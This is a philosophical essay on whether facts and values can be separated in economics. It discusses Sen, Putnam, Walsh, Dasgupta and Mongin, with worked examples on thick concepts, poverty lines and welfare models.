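Sen's 1967 paper is about judgments of what is good or right. *Description as Choice* (Sen, 1980) is about statements of fact. Anyone who describes something has to choose a few of the endless true statements about it, and which ones are worth choosing depends on what the description is for.

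A comparison that Putnam quotes from Sen's work on development illustrates this. African Americans have much higher incomes than people in China or in the Indian state of Kerala, but in Sen's figures, men in China and Kerala were decidedly more likely than African American men to survive to old age. Both descriptions are true, though they rank the groups in opposite orders. An economist studying where a company could sell more cars will report the incomes, but if she is studying who is deprived, reporting only incomes would leave out something important.

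A moral concern may guide the choice of what to report without making the report a moral judgment. Someone who does not care whether men in Kerala live long can check the survival rates and will get the same result. Max Weber similarly said that a social scientist's ethical values guide the choice of question but must not dictate the answer. Putnam is sure that Sen would agree with Weber about this. Putnam's own objection to Weber is that the words social scientists use to give the answer are often ethically coloured too, which is a different claim from Sen's and needs its own argument.

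Sen's writing on India illustrates how far a purpose can justify a selection of facts. According to Des Gasper's *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* (2023), Sen deliberately emphasises India's long history of public argument, partly because British imperial stereotypes had obscured it and partly because democracy and secularism can build on it. He does not present it as the only relevant picture. But Gasper thinks that Sen sometimes claims more, as when he writes that the subcontinent has a particularly strong tradition of dialogue. Gasper finds this strained, as if the emperors Ashoka and Akbar, whom Sen admires for their tolerance, had been typical rulers. A historian may write about Akbar for any purpose, but only evidence can show whether he was typical.

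A report on AI can mislead through its selection of facts without stating anything false. Suppose a government published the 55-fold rise in consumption that Jones's forty years of AI would bring, but not the one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Its citizens could fairly complain that it had left out what they most needed to know, but they would have no reason to doubt the arithmetic.

### What the technician can accept

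In 1967 Sen showed that facts can give people reasons to change their values. In 1980 he argued that people's purposes, which often include their values, determine which facts they describe. Neither argument implies that a fact is itself evaluative.

The imaginary technician with no view about what is good could therefore agree that a minister should reconsider her policy when new estimates arrive, and that the minister has to say which quantities she wants estimated. The technician could still insist that her estimate of the hazard rate does not depend on anyone's moral views. To show that she is wrong, a critic has to find a value judgment in how she reaches the number or in the meaning of the words that define it.

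Robbins's claim that there is no room for argument about ends is harder to defend, because an economist could reject it while accepting that every parameter is a fact. If the claim is false, economists could argue about the values in a social welfare function, and the person who supplies those values would have some reason to listen.

### Putnam's complaint about the early Sen

Putnam admires Sen's 1967 paper but thinks Sen conceded too much in it to the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare. According to Hare, a value judgment is a kind of prescription, so anyone who sincerely accepts one must also accept a corresponding command. Sen wrote that "Capital punishment should be abolished", in its purely prescriptive use, conveys only the speaker's agreement to the imperative "Let us abolish capital punishment". He said he was not taking a position on whether all value judgments are prescriptions and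 would consider only those that are. Putnam replies that Sen nevertheless used all sorts of everyday value judgments as examples, without arguing that they fit Hare's account.

Putnam first objects that a person can make a value judgment without accepting the command it is supposed to imply. A citizen can say she knows she should try to get capital punishment abolished, but that she does not feel like engaging in politics or is not a very good citizen. She understands and means what she says, although she does not accept the command. People who are bored, weak or in despair often fail to want what they judge to be good.

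Putnam also objects to Sen's account of words such as "barbarous" and "courageous", which both describe and evaluate. Sen had followed Hare in splitting their meaning into a prescription and a factual part. For "barbarous", the factual part was that a thing has features people usually associate with barbarity. Putnam calls this "a stupendous mistake". If "courageous" meant "fits the accepted standards of courage", Socrates would have contradicted himself by saying that those standards wrongly include rashness. But his listeners could have understood the point and might have come to accept it. Likewise, someone who says that most people fail to see that capital punishment is barbarous is not misusing the word.

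These criticisms do not damage the distinction between basic and non-basic judgments. The pacifist and the minister can find out what would change their minds, whether their judgments are commands, beliefs or something else. Sen's concessions to Robbins and Ayer even strengthen his case against them, because they cannot dismiss his conclusion by rejecting his theory of ethics. Putnam agrees that facts can bear on value judgments "even if we accept the positivist conception of what a 'fact' is".

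The criticisms matter more for the charge against welfare models. Hare's framework allows for statements that inform, statements that prescribe, and statements that a philosopher can separate into an informative part and a prescriptive part. If every word in a model can be separated this way, the technician can keep the informative part and give the prescriptive part back to the minister. Putnam thinks Sen later abandoned this framework entirely and could not have done his work on poverty and development within it.

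The economist Vivian Walsh saw the same connection. Walsh (2003), in *Sen after Putnam*, argued that Sen had drawn out the moral implications of classical economics but remained open to attack from economists who think that science must be free of values, and that Putnam's book answered those economists. Sen (2005) commented on the article in the same journal, in *Walsh on Sen After Putnam*. By then Sen had long given argument a larger role in judgments about values than he had in 1967. In a passage that Putnam quotes, Sen wrote that economists need weights to combine income, health and other goods into one measure of poverty, and that a society should settle the range of acceptable weights through public discussion and "a reasoned 'consensus'".

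## Putnam's three arguments against the dichotomy

Putnam claims that some statements of fact may themselves be value judgments, which Sen's two papers did not claim. Putnam set out his reasons in three lectures at Northwestern University's law school in November 2000, which open *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*.

Putnam accepts that facts and values differ. He follows John Dewey, who objected to turning useful distinctions into dichotomies. A distinction is useful for some purposes and may have borderline cases. For example, people can distinguish chemical judgments from other judgments without supposing that all the others have something in common. A dichotomy puts every meaningful judgment in one of two classes, with no mixed cases. The fact/value dichotomy also includes the claim that reasons can settle questions of fact but not of value.

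So "robins have feathers" can be a fact and "murder is wrong" a value judgment even if the dichotomy is false. *Value-free economics?*, a commentary on a later book by Putnam and Walsh, notes that they reject the strict division there, but not the existence of facts or of values. A reader persuaded by Sen could reject the verdict and keep the division, so Putnam needs separate arguments against each.

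### What the positivists meant by a fact

The logical positivists did most to spread the dichotomy, and they sorted sentences into three groups. Analytic sentences, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what their words mean. Synthetic sentences, such as "robins have feathers", depend on how the world is, so people have to check them by observation. The positivists called everything else nonsense, though they allowed that it might express feelings or work as a disguised command. They put mathematics in the analytic group and ethics among the nonsense.

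Ethical sentences are not analytic, so on the positivists' scheme they could count as knowledge only if they stated facts. Putnam complains that the positivists hardly looked at ethics before dismissing it, and that their dismissal rested entirely on their idea of a fact.

At first the positivists thought of a fact as something a person can check with the senses. Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, held in 1928 that every factual statement could in principle be translated into statements about someone's sense experience. On this view cruelty cannot be a fact, because no sense detects it. But nobody can see an electron either, and after Jean Perrin's 1909 experiments on the jittering of tiny particles, almost all working physicists believed in atoms. The positivists admired physics, so they could not keep a definition of "fact" that left atoms out.

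Carnap relaxed the definition in 1936 and abandoned the strict requirement in 1938. From then on, he let a theory use words such as "electron" without defining them through observation, provided that the theory as a whole helped people predict what they would observe. As a result, people could test only the whole theory against experience, not a single sentence about electrons.

The positivists still thought they could divide a theory into an analytic part, made up of mathematics, logic and definitions, and a factual part. In 1951 the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine attacked this division as well. If an experiment seems to show that energy is not conserved, for example, physicists may look for an undetected particle before they give up the principle of conservation. To that extent they treat the principle as a convention. But they adopted it because it fitted their experiments, and they could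 drop it if it stopped helping them. So it is pointless to ask whether the principle is really a definition or a finding. Quine compared the whole of science to a pale grey fabric, "black with fact and white with convention", and said he had found no reason to think any thread was entirely black or entirely white.

Walsh wrote in 1987 that if science is black with fact and white with convention, it might also be "red with values". The positivists could not rule this out by examining scientific statements one at a time, because they had agreed that experience tests those statements only as a whole.

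Putnam concludes that the positivists' argument for the dichotomy was in ruins, and this seems right. But the dichotomy could still be true even though that argument fails. Walsh wrote only that science *might* be red with values, as far as the positivists could tell, so someone still has to show that it does contain them.

Putnam thinks Quine went too far when he denied that there was any sense in calling some truths analytic. "All bachelors are unmarried" is still trivially true because of what it means, and Quine later conceded this. If the collapse of the analytic-synthetic dichotomy left plain cases on both sides, the collapse of the fact-value dichotomy might too, and "twelve patients died" may still be a plain fact.

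Later philosophers defended a division on other grounds. Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, proposed that the absolute truth about the world is whatever a finished physics would state, from no particular point of view. He allowed that ethical statements can be true, but only relative to some social world. Putnam quotes Walsh's reply, which is aimed at economists. A company may lose money on a shade of green that customers dislike, and a drought may ruin grassland, but "green" and probably "grass" would not appear in a finished physics. Neither would "consumption" or "a year of life". An economist therefore cannot use Williams's division to separate Jones's growth boost from ethics, because it places both outside the absolute truth about the world.

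### Was this fair to the positivists?

Putnam also argues that positivism taught economists after 1932 that values were beyond argument, which left them unable to judge how well people live. O'Neill and Uebel (2008), in *Logical Empiricism as Critical Theory?*, object that critics of positivism trace its influence on economists such as Robbins but seldom look at what the positivists wrote about economics. Otto Neurath, who belonged to the Vienna Circle with Carnap, wrote a good deal about economics, and his views were nearly the opposite of those Putnam attributes to positivism.

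Neurath thought that people compare one another's welfare all the time. In 1917 he wrote that a child at play is happier than a man who has been shot in the stomach. He admitted that nobody can observe another person's feelings, so he proposed to compare conditions that anyone can observe, such as hours of work, food, clothing and housing. He later added whether institutions bully or humiliate people, which he thought could matter more than a change in diet. He compared the standard of living to health, which also has many dimensions, and rejected any single measure of it, in money or anything else. O'Neill and Uebel point out how close this is to Sen's view.

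Neurath's example shows that someone could be a positivist and still do the kind of welfare economics that Putnam wants, so positivism alone cannot explain why most economists stopped doing it. Colander and Su's evidence that the economists' distinction is older than positivism supports the same conclusion. But the objection is weaker against Putnam's philosophical argument, which deals directly with Carnap's account of facts. Neurath, too, wanted to keep words of praise and blame out of social science. He recommended that historians write that one man "kills" another rather than "murders" him. O'Neill and Uebel concede that this policy is hard to reconcile with his own use of words such as "humiliated". One would expect this conflict if Putnam's argument about "cruel" is right.

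### Choosing between theories

Suppose an economy grew by 2.1%, 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.2% and 1.8% in five successive years, and an economist wants to forecast the next two. She could draw a flat line at 2%, which misses the figures by up to 0.2 percentage points. She could also fit a curve with five adjustable numbers, which passes through every figure. The curve predicts that the economy will shrink by 0.4% next year and 6.1% the year after.

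Almost any economist would choose the line, although the curve fits the data better. She would probably explain that the line is simpler and its forecast more plausible. Simplicity, plausibility and coherence with what people already have good reason to believe are epistemic values, which Robbins could accept on Scarantino's reading. Putnam follows Charles Peirce, who founded the pragmatist school to which Dewey belonged, in holding that judgments of this kind are real value judgments, because they are about how people ought to reason.

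His example from physics is the theory of gravity that the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead published in 1922 as a rival to Einstein's. Both theories agreed with special relativity and predicted the bending of light by gravity, the departure of Mercury's orbit from Newton's laws, and the exact orbit of the Moon. According to Putnam, physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's some fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that could decide between them.

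Several philosophers tried to show that scientists can do without such judgments. Carnap looked for a mechanical procedure that would choose between hypotheses, but the ones he found handled only simple problems, such as estimating the share of red balls in an urn from a sample. Hans Reichenbach, who supervised Putnam's doctorate, wanted to reduce all reasoning from experience to the rule that we should expect the frequencies seen so far to continue. Even if he had succeeded, the rule would have guaranteed the right answer only in the long run, which does not help anyone who has to choose a theory now. Karl Popper proposed that scientists test every theory that observation could refute and keep the survivors. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski wrote to Popper that he would not claim this if he received as many crazy theories as Bronowski did.

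Putnam uses a point from the philosopher Roderick Firth to reject the view that simplicity is only a tool, not a value, which scientists prefer because simple theories have more often turned out to be true. Nobody can count how often simple theories have been true without first deciding which theories are true, and people decide that by using simplicity, coherence and similar criteria.

The economist with the five growth figures would run into the same difficulty. She might say that curves with many adjustable numbers have forecast badly in the past. But that record is equally consistent with the hypothesis that such curves fail until this year and succeed from now on. She would be right to dismiss this hypothesis as silly, but her reason would be the same preference she was trying to justify. Putnam thinks she should keep the preference, and says that a circular justification is "justification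 enough for most of us".

J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher, argued that goodness would have to be a very strange property, and that people would need a special faculty to detect it. Putnam points out that people have no sense organ for simplicity either. Others argue that values must be subjective because cultures disagree about them, but cultures also disagree about which beliefs are plausible. Physics relies on judgments of simplicity and plausibility, so if these arguments discredit ethics, they discredit physics too. Robbins therefore could not say that ends are not open to argument merely because judgments about them are value judgments.

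### Epistemic values are not moral values

The technician can accept nearly all of this. She uses simplicity when she fits a line to growth figures, but she would fit the same line whether she wished humanity well or wanted it gone. According to O'Neill and Uebel, the positivists held that scientists commit themselves to finding accurate, well-confirmed theories and judge their methods as means to that goal. This commitment is a value, but not a moral or political one.

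Firth's point weakens this reply slightly, since the evidence that simplicity serves the goal itself depends on simplicity. But a standard does not become a moral one because people can defend it only in a circle. Putnam accepts that epistemic values serve a different concern from ethical ones, namely describing the world correctly. He objects only to concluding from this that epistemic values are objective and ethical values are not. His counterexample is mathematics, where people can be right or wrong even though, in his view, it does not describe a set of objects.

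The comparison between science and ethics is also weaker than Putnam suggests when it comes to how disagreements end. If the economist had trusted the curve and the economy grew by 2% again, her forecast would be more than two points out, and she would probably count this against the curve herself. Putnam could say that giving weight to failed forecasts is another epistemic value, and it is, but both sides of the quarrel share it. It is harder to name something that would help settle the disagreement between Robbins and his visitor from the caste society in the same way.

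The argument still works against anyone who trusts science and regards every value judgment as a matter of taste, but it does not show that moral opinions affect any estimate. A different argument for that claim starts from the harm a mistaken estimate would do, and it matters most for the hazard rate.

### "Cruel"

Putnam's remaining argument is that a single word can both describe and evaluate. If a parent asks what her child's teacher is like and hears that he is very cruel, she learns something about how he behaves and also hears him criticised, without anyone having to add that he is not a good teacher. Yet a historian can write that a king's cruelties provoked a rebellion, and other historians can check whether this is true.

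Williams named concepts of this kind "thick" in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts them with thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong". Calling an action wrong condemns it but barely describes it, while calling it selfish also says that the agent put herself ahead of others. Putnam calls this mixture of description and evaluation entanglement, and he argues that because of it the dichotomy cannot classify a word like "cruel".

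One reply is to deny that such words state facts, as Hume did with the vice of a murder. Few philosophers want to extend his answer to every thick word, because there are so many. Someone who calls an argument weak or a carpenter skilful seems to be describing the argument or the carpenter.

### Hare's "rude"

Hare, by contrast, treated "rude" as a plain description. In his example, one boy in a classroom spat in another's face, and the victim hit him. The teacher told the victim that hitting the boy was rude. When the class went back to work, the victim grinned at the other boy and agreed that it was. Hare thought this showed that a person can agree that an action fits the description "rude" without being committed to thinking any the worse of it.

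Putnam has a better explanation of the grin. The boy may well think there is something wrong with rudeness but that the other boy deserved it this time. Sen's shopper, who thinks one coat is nicer but buys the other, is in a similar position. Putnam adds that it is worth telling someone that it is sometimes right to be rude, but hardly worth telling him that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant. The first remark has a point because people hear "rude" as a criticism.

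Philippa Foot, an English philosopher, had used the same word, "rude", for a more ambitious purpose in 1958. She argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must accept that it is rude. If "rude" is a criticism, then a neutral description leads directly to an evaluation, which closes Hume's gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply modelled on one of Hare's. The same reasoning would lead from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd", and then to "this is bad in a way". But someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display can accept the description and reject the conclusion without contradiction.

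Putnam does not need Foot's argument, and his own is in tension with it. Foot starts from a neutral description that is enough for a remark to count as rude. Putnam doubts that any neutral description can replace a thick concept. If he is right, a person who reasons from "the king was cruel" to "the king should have been stopped" does not cross Hume's gap, because one of the premises is already an evaluation. Entanglement is a problem for people who assume that every premise is purely an "is" or purely an "ought".

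### Splitting the word in two

Most defenders of the dichotomy split thick words into a description and an attitude, much as Hare and the early Sen did with "barbarous". Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, illustrated the split with "anaemia". A doctor can say how few red blood cells make a patient anaemic without judging whether anaemia is bad for the patient. Nagel thought social scientists could treat "cruel" and "deceitful" the same way, keeping the description and setting aside the appraisal.

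The split does work for "anaemia", because a technician can count red blood cells without judging whether it is good to have them. Hare seems to have split "cruel" into the description "causes deep suffering" and the appraisal "wrong". Putnam gives counterexamples in both directions. Surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop her from ever using her talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. "Deep suffering" also isn't a neutral description, since "suffering" means more than pain and "deep" means more than a large amount.

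The philosopher John McDowell gave a general reason to doubt that a longer description would do better than Hare's. If some neutral description covered exactly the cruel actions, someone who did not know why people object to cruelty could learn the description and classify new cases correctly. McDowell thought that such a person would sooner or later go wrong. O'Neill and Uebel agree, and apply the point to punishments. When a prison invents a new punishment, no list of features taken from the old ones will settle whether it is cruel. People decide by asking whether it is the sort of thing they condemned in the old ones.

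The conclusion is narrower than it may look. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, think that "just", applied to a distribution of income, can be split into a description and the thin concept "good". On their analysis, a just distribution is one that is good because of certain features of how the shares are spread, but the word does not specify those features. An outsider who knows only that justice has to do with shares therefore cannot tell which distributions are just, because she does not know which features make a distribution good.

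If this is right, Putnam is wrong to say that nobody can separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept. But the separation helps the technician very little. Suppose she has to record whether a country's incomes are distributed justly. One economist thinks equal shares make a distribution good, and another thinks a distribution is good if people keep what they earn. They agree on the analysis of "just" and on every figure in the tax records, but one answers "yes" and the other "no". The technician has no view about what is good, so she must leave the answer blank whether or not philosophers can separate the two parts.

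### Meaning or use

Another reply is that the evaluation comes from how people use the word, not from its meaning. The English philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that "frugal" is usually praise but becomes a complaint when applied to someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. If the same word can praise or blame, perhaps its meaning is neutral.

Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, has developed this idea in detail. He observes that people who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" will not say "Isolde is chaste", but are also reluctant to say that she isn't chaste or to ask whether she is. If praise were part of what the sentence asserts, a denial or a question should be free of it. The reluctance makes sense if speakers normally take the praise for granted when they use the word. They can sometimes withdraw it, for example by saying that Isolde can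 truthfully be described as chaste, whether or not that is a good thing.

There is evidence on the other side. "That was cruel, and not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction. A 2021 study by Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people do judge such direct denials odd. Väyrynen replies that less direct ways of withdrawing the evaluation still sound acceptable, and the matter remains open.

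If Väyrynen is right, Putnam loses his best example of a judgment that is both factual and evaluative by virtue of its meaning, and the technician may write "cruel" in a report as long as she warns her readers that she does not mean it as criticism. But the warning would not tell her which actions to list as cruel. Väyrynen agrees that people can seldom replace a thick word with a neutral phrase, and he suggests that this may be because what counts as rude or generous shifts with the context.

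### Understanding a value without sharing it

O'Neill and Uebel offer the technician more practical help. They accept that applying a thick concept requires grasping its evaluative point, but deny that it requires endorsing that point. People who think chastity is no virtue can still understand why others admire it and tell which behaviour those others would call chaste. Otherwise they could not criticise the ideal. Similarly, an economist who thinks freedom involves more than the absence of interference can still investigate whether markets reduce interference.

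Putnam allows for this when he writes that a skilled user of a thick concept must be able to identify with the relevant point of view "at least in imagination". Anthropologists do so as part of their work. The technician could do it too, if she can understand other people's moral views without having any of her own. She could then count the cruel punishments in a prison as the prison's critics would.

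A problem arises when the critics disagree. Suppose the prison imposed 200 punishments last year, of which 10 were beatings and 40 were more than a month of solitary confinement. One group of critics thinks only the beatings were cruel, so the rate of cruel punishment is 5%. Another group also counts the solitary confinement, so the rate is 25%. The technician can report both figures and say whose standard each one follows. This is close to Neurath's advice to say only that something is just according to the rules of a certain nation at a certain date. O'Neill and Uebel object that people within one nation often dispute what is just, and the same holds for the critics of one prison.

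If an equation takes only one rate, somebody has to choose between 5% and 25%. More records from the prison will not help with that choice, because both groups agree on what happened there.

She could avoid the word and count beatings and months of solitary confinement separately. That is often the honest course, but it can lose information. O'Neill and Uebel recall Sen's example of Indian officials who replaced "poverty" and "unemployed" with "weaker section of the Indian population". The new phrase was supposed to be neutral, but it was misleading because the people it described did most of the heavy work.

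### What this means for a number

Jones sets the growth boost at 10% a year. As a reader of Quine could point out, this figure depends on many conventions and other beliefs, such as how to correct for inflation. Anyone who estimated it would also prefer simple trends to complicated ones, which a reader of Firth could add. But physicists also rely on conventions and simplicity when they measure the mass of the electron, so neither point gives more reason to suspect a moral judgment in a growth rate than in a mass, or in the hazard rate than in the growth boost. To show that a parameter in a welfare model contains a moral judgment, a critic has to find a judgment in it that would not turn up in any other science.

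Thick concepts can supply such a judgment, because only some numbers depend on them. The number of people who died of cruel treatment in a prison depends on one's view of cruelty, whereas the total number who died there does not. How much the first number depends on that view varies. If the prison had used only beatings, both groups of critics would have reported the same rate despite their disagreement about solitary confinement.

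Whether a parameter contains a thick concept depends on its definition, and its name can mislead. Economists sometimes add the unemployment rate to the inflation rate and call the total the "misery index". "Misery" sounds like a thick concept, but a technician can calculate the index without knowing what misery is. The name may still lead a reader to think that a country with an index of 14 is twice as miserable as one with an index of 7. "Incidents per thousand arrests" sounds neutral, but if the police force's handbook defines an incident as a use of excessive force, whoever counts the incidents has to decide how much force is too much.

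Reading the list of symbols is therefore not enough to settle the charge against Jones's model. We also have to ask what would count as an instance of each one, and whether "existential catastrophe" is a thick concept when people use it for what the hazard rate measures. Putnam thinks nearly all the terms Sen and his followers use to judge how well people live are entangled, including "well nourished", "premature mortality" and "self-respect". These are less clear cases than "cruel". A doctor might define "well nourished" much as she defines "anaemic", by what a body needs to function, though she would first have to say what the body should be able to do. The concept of poverty raises the same difficulty, and Putnam and Walsh disagreed with the economist Partha Dasgupta over it.

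## The poverty line: Putnam and Walsh against Dasgupta

A poverty line is an income below which a government or a researcher counts people as poor. Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), imagines asking a sample of economists which of several statements express value judgments. He expects nearly all to pick "The more equal the income distribution, the more just it is," and most to leave out a comparison of income and wealth on the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. But he expects them to disagree about "People with less than $5 a day are living in a state of poverty."

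Those who see no value judgment in the $5 statement may be thinking of a household survey. Interviewers can find out how much people live on, and a statistician can compare the answers with $5 without any opinion about how people ought to live. Those who do see a value judgment may be thinking of the word "poverty". If it only meant "having less than $5 a day", the statement would be uninformative. Anyone who makes the statement to inform us is claiming that these people lack what a person needs for a decent life, and a survey cannot establish what counts as decent.

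Whether poverty is found to have risen or fallen can depend on where the line is drawn. Suppose that 20 of a village's 100 inhabitants live on less than $3 a day, 10 on between $3 and $5, and 70 on more. A few years after the government builds a road to the village, the numbers are 10, 30 and 60. An economist who draws the line at $3 reports that poverty has halved, from 20% to 10%. A colleague who draws it at $5 reports that it has risen from 30% to 40%. They agree on everybody's income before and after, so another survey would not resolve their apparent disagreement about the effect of roads.

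### Dasgupta: the ethics is already there

Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who has written about destitution and the natural environment, thinks that economists mostly disagree about facts. In *What Do Economists Analyze and Why* (2005), he reviews the history of development economics, the study of poor countries, and finds that economists speak and write as though they share their values and differ over the facts. He contrasts this with the common view that people disagree about policy because they have different ideas of a good life, or of how much one person may lose so that another can gain.

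Some ethicists have concluded that modern economics is an ethical desert. Dasgupta answers that economists rarely discuss ethics because they regard the ethical foundations of their field as settled. Bergson and Samuelson laid these foundations more than fifty years earlier with the social welfare function, and Dasgupta thinks they are broad enough to include the main ethical theories as special cases.

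For example, suppose two people would live on $3 and $30 a day under one policy, and on $4 and $12 under another. Someone who thinks an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good adds up the incomes and prefers the first policy, by $33 to $16. Someone who cares only about the worse-off person prefers the second, where that person has $4 instead of $3. Each can write her view as a social welfare function, and an economist can work out which policies suit either view.

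Dasgupta has a good answer to the charge that economics is an ethical desert. A doctor who compares two antibiotics does not argue that infections are bad, and an economist who compares two irrigation schemes may be silent about hunger for the same reason. Whether a scheme raises the harvests of small farmers is also a question of fact, which economists can get wrong.

However, the foundations are broad enough to suit both people in the example, so they cannot determine which of the two policies a government should choose. Economists have agreed on a useful way to write down ethical views, but they still have to argue about which view to write down.

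Dasgupta's evidence about how economists talk is also weaker than it looks. Economists who speak as though they agree on values may really agree, or they may not notice that they disagree because they use the same word, such as "poverty". The two economists in the village would speak this way, each citing figures and neither mentioning ethics.

### Putnam and Walsh's answer

Putnam and Walsh replied in the same journal with *A Response to Dasgupta* (2007). They said that Dasgupta had seriously misread Putnam's view of entanglement, and they attacked the idea that work from so long ago had given economics a complete ethics. In a longer article, *Facts, Theories, Values and Destitution in the Works of Sir Partha Dasgupta* (2007), they argued that Bergson and Samuelson had wanted to help economists avoid ethical commitments altogether, not to supply an ethics.

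This is unfair to Bergson, who urged economists to study the values of their community. It is more accurate about Samuelson, who said that an economist may work out the consequences of value judgments that he does not share. Putnam and Walsh are right that an economist can use a social welfare function without holding any ethical view, so its existence does not show that economists have agreed on an ethical view.

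Putnam and Walsh also argued that Dasgupta had misdescribed his own achievement, because his books on poverty and destitution combine rigorous models with moral philosophy and humane values. In *Entanglement throughout Economic Science* (2009), they added that he had embraced the entanglement of facts and values in his 1993 book, which cites Putnam. The "social evaluation function" in that book openly compares one person's well-being with another's, which Hicks and Kaldor had tried to avoid.

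Dasgupta's 2001 book on well-being and the natural environment supports Putnam and Walsh. According to 椿 (2022), *経済発展を測定する指標についての一考察*, a Japanese working paper on measures of development, Dasgupta includes in a generation's "consumption" not only food, housing and health care but also leisure, legal aid, and civil and political freedoms, all weighted to reflect their distribution among people. A statistician can count bags of rice and record which freedoms the law protects, but she cannot tell from these records how much rice a freedom is worth.

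Dasgupta then measures whether a country is getting richer by adding up the changes in its factories, skills, knowledge and natural resources. He values each asset at an accounting price, the improvement in the quality of life that a little more of it would bring. Suppose a country builds factories worth 50 and clears 100 hectares of forest. If the accounting price of a hectare is 0.4, the country is richer by 10, and if the price is 0.6, it is poorer by 10.

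Two economists can agree on how many factories and hectares of forest there are and still use different prices. They may disagree about what the forest would have provided, which is a factual disagreement of the kind Dasgupta has in mind. But they may also give different weight to the well-being of people a century from now.

Values may also affect these prices through the demands of the people who live in the country. If villagers come to treasure a forest, its price may rise. An economist can record that change without making a value judgment of her own. She does have to make one when she decides how much weight to give future generations, unless somebody else sets that weight for her.

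Dasgupta (2007), in *Reply to Putnam and Walsh*, began, as he had in 2005, with social thinkers who trace political differences to differences in people's ethics. But Putnam cared about whether a statement of fact can contain a value judgment, which is a separate issue from where disagreements come from. Even if Dasgupta is right that most disputes in development economics are about facts, Putnam could still be right about the word "poverty". The village example shows only that a dispute about the word can be mistaken for a dispute about the facts.

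### Where Putnam and Walsh claim too much

In the longer of the two 2007 articles, Putnam and Walsh also suggest that economists paid by companies or governments might like to revive the positivist claim that science can exclude values. That motive might explain why some economists believe the claim, but it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The suggestion is also odd in an article that praises Dasgupta for his humane values.

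Putnam and Walsh go furthest in their 2009 article, where they argue that a separate branch called welfare economics makes no sense because facts and values are entangled throughout economics. Li (2019), in *Morality and value neutrality in economics*, points out that their general case depends mostly on epistemic values such as coherence and plausibility, which physicists also rely on. To show that moral values are involved, Putnam and Walsh need words such as "poverty" and "destitution", which an economist who studies exchange rates may never use.

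Li thinks that every economic argument starts from assumptions about people's ends, and that economists have no special expertise in comparing the moral standards behind those ends. On this view, an economist can tell a government how to get the most people above $5 a day but has no more authority than anyone else to say that $5 is the right line. Li seems right about authority, but the economist may still know facts about what $5 buys that would lead the government to move the line, as in Sen's cases.

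### What Su and Colander found

Huei-chun Su and David Colander concluded in 2013 that the two sides had largely misunderstood each other. 椿 reports that they used Scarantino's classification of views about science and values. A naive positivist thinks scientists can keep out values of every kind. A separatist, like Robbins on Scarantino's reading, wants to keep out only moral and political values, and only from the formulation and testing of hypotheses. A non-separatist thinks moral and political values enter that work too.

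Su and Colander count Dasgupta as a separatist, in the tradition of Mill and Keynes. They think that Putnam and Walsh, who are non-separatists, mistook him for a naive positivist and therefore aimed many of their arguments at a view he didn't hold.

The two sides agree on a good deal. In *Value-free economics?*, the reviewer illustrates Putnam and Walsh's position by asking whether famine is worse than having enough food. An economist who kept strictly to positive economics would have to say that it depends on what you value, an answer the reviewer calls idiotic. But Dasgupta would hardly give that answer. He thinks economists don't discuss the badness of famine because they take it for granted.

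The separatist tradition also aimed to limit what economists claim for their theories. Putnam and Walsh could share that aim, since the economists whom Putnam criticises usually claim too much. Colander and Su trace the tradition back to Nassau Senior, who wrote in 1836 that an economist's conclusions do not entitle him to add "a single syllable of advice", because he has studied only one of the many causes of a people's welfare.

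The remaining disagreement is about cases like the village. A separatist can say that economists draw the poverty line as part of choosing the problem, before the scientific work begins, and that the science is counting the people below it. Putnam and Walsh can answer that the hypothesis was "the road reduced poverty". Nobody can test this without deciding who is poor, and the result depends on that decision.

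The separatist could then change the hypothesis to "the road reduced the number of people living on less than $5 a day", which an economist can test without deciding who is poor. Dasgupta's separation works if that is all people wanted to know. If they wanted to know about poverty, they still have to judge whether $5 was the right line. So Putnam and Walsh are right about the word "poverty", but their point doesn't apply to a large body of economics, where Dasgupta's separation still holds.

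### Four positions on neutrality

Mongin wanted to know how large that body is. He distinguishes four positions on whether economists should make value judgments in their professional work:

- Strong neutrality: economists should never make them. Robbins wanted economic science to follow this rule.
- Weak neutrality: economists may make them, and sometimes should, but only a few standard ones that they keep apart from their factual claims. Bergson and Samuelson thought they were doing this.
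- Strong non-neutrality: economists make them all the time, because their concepts are full of them. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal argued for this view.
- Weak non-neutrality: economists make many value judgments, some of which are hard to notice or impossible to separate from judgments of fact, but plenty of economic statements contain none. Mongin defends this position.

Mongin points out, against Myrdal, that an economist can study income inequality in France without thinking it is good or bad. She has presumably decided that the subject is worth her time, but this does not affect what her figures mean. Economists also measure tonnes of cement, the number of supermarkets and income tax rates without making value judgements.

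Strong neutrality fails for a different reason. Some of Robbins's successors at the LSE tried to turn welfare economics into a purely factual science by redefining its terms. Instead of "X is better than Y", economists would say that everyone would choose X over Y if they had the choice. Mongin replies that this removes the reason anyone cared about the theorems of welfare economics. Similarly, if an economist defines poverty as having less than $5 a day, she makes no value judgment when she calls such people poor, but she also no longer tells her readers that anything is wrong.

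The two weak positions that remain differ over what Mongin calls the containment claim. This claim holds that the value judgments economists need are few, easy to identify, and separable from their judgments of fact. If it is true, an economist can list her value judgments on the first page of a report, and a reader who rejects one can replace it and keep the rest.

The containment claim makes the technical view of welfare models attractive, but the village example is a problem for it. If asked for her value judgments, the economist who used the $5 line might say that she favours equality, or that a change is good if it helps someone and harms no one. She would probably not think to mention the line, because she regards it as part of her data.

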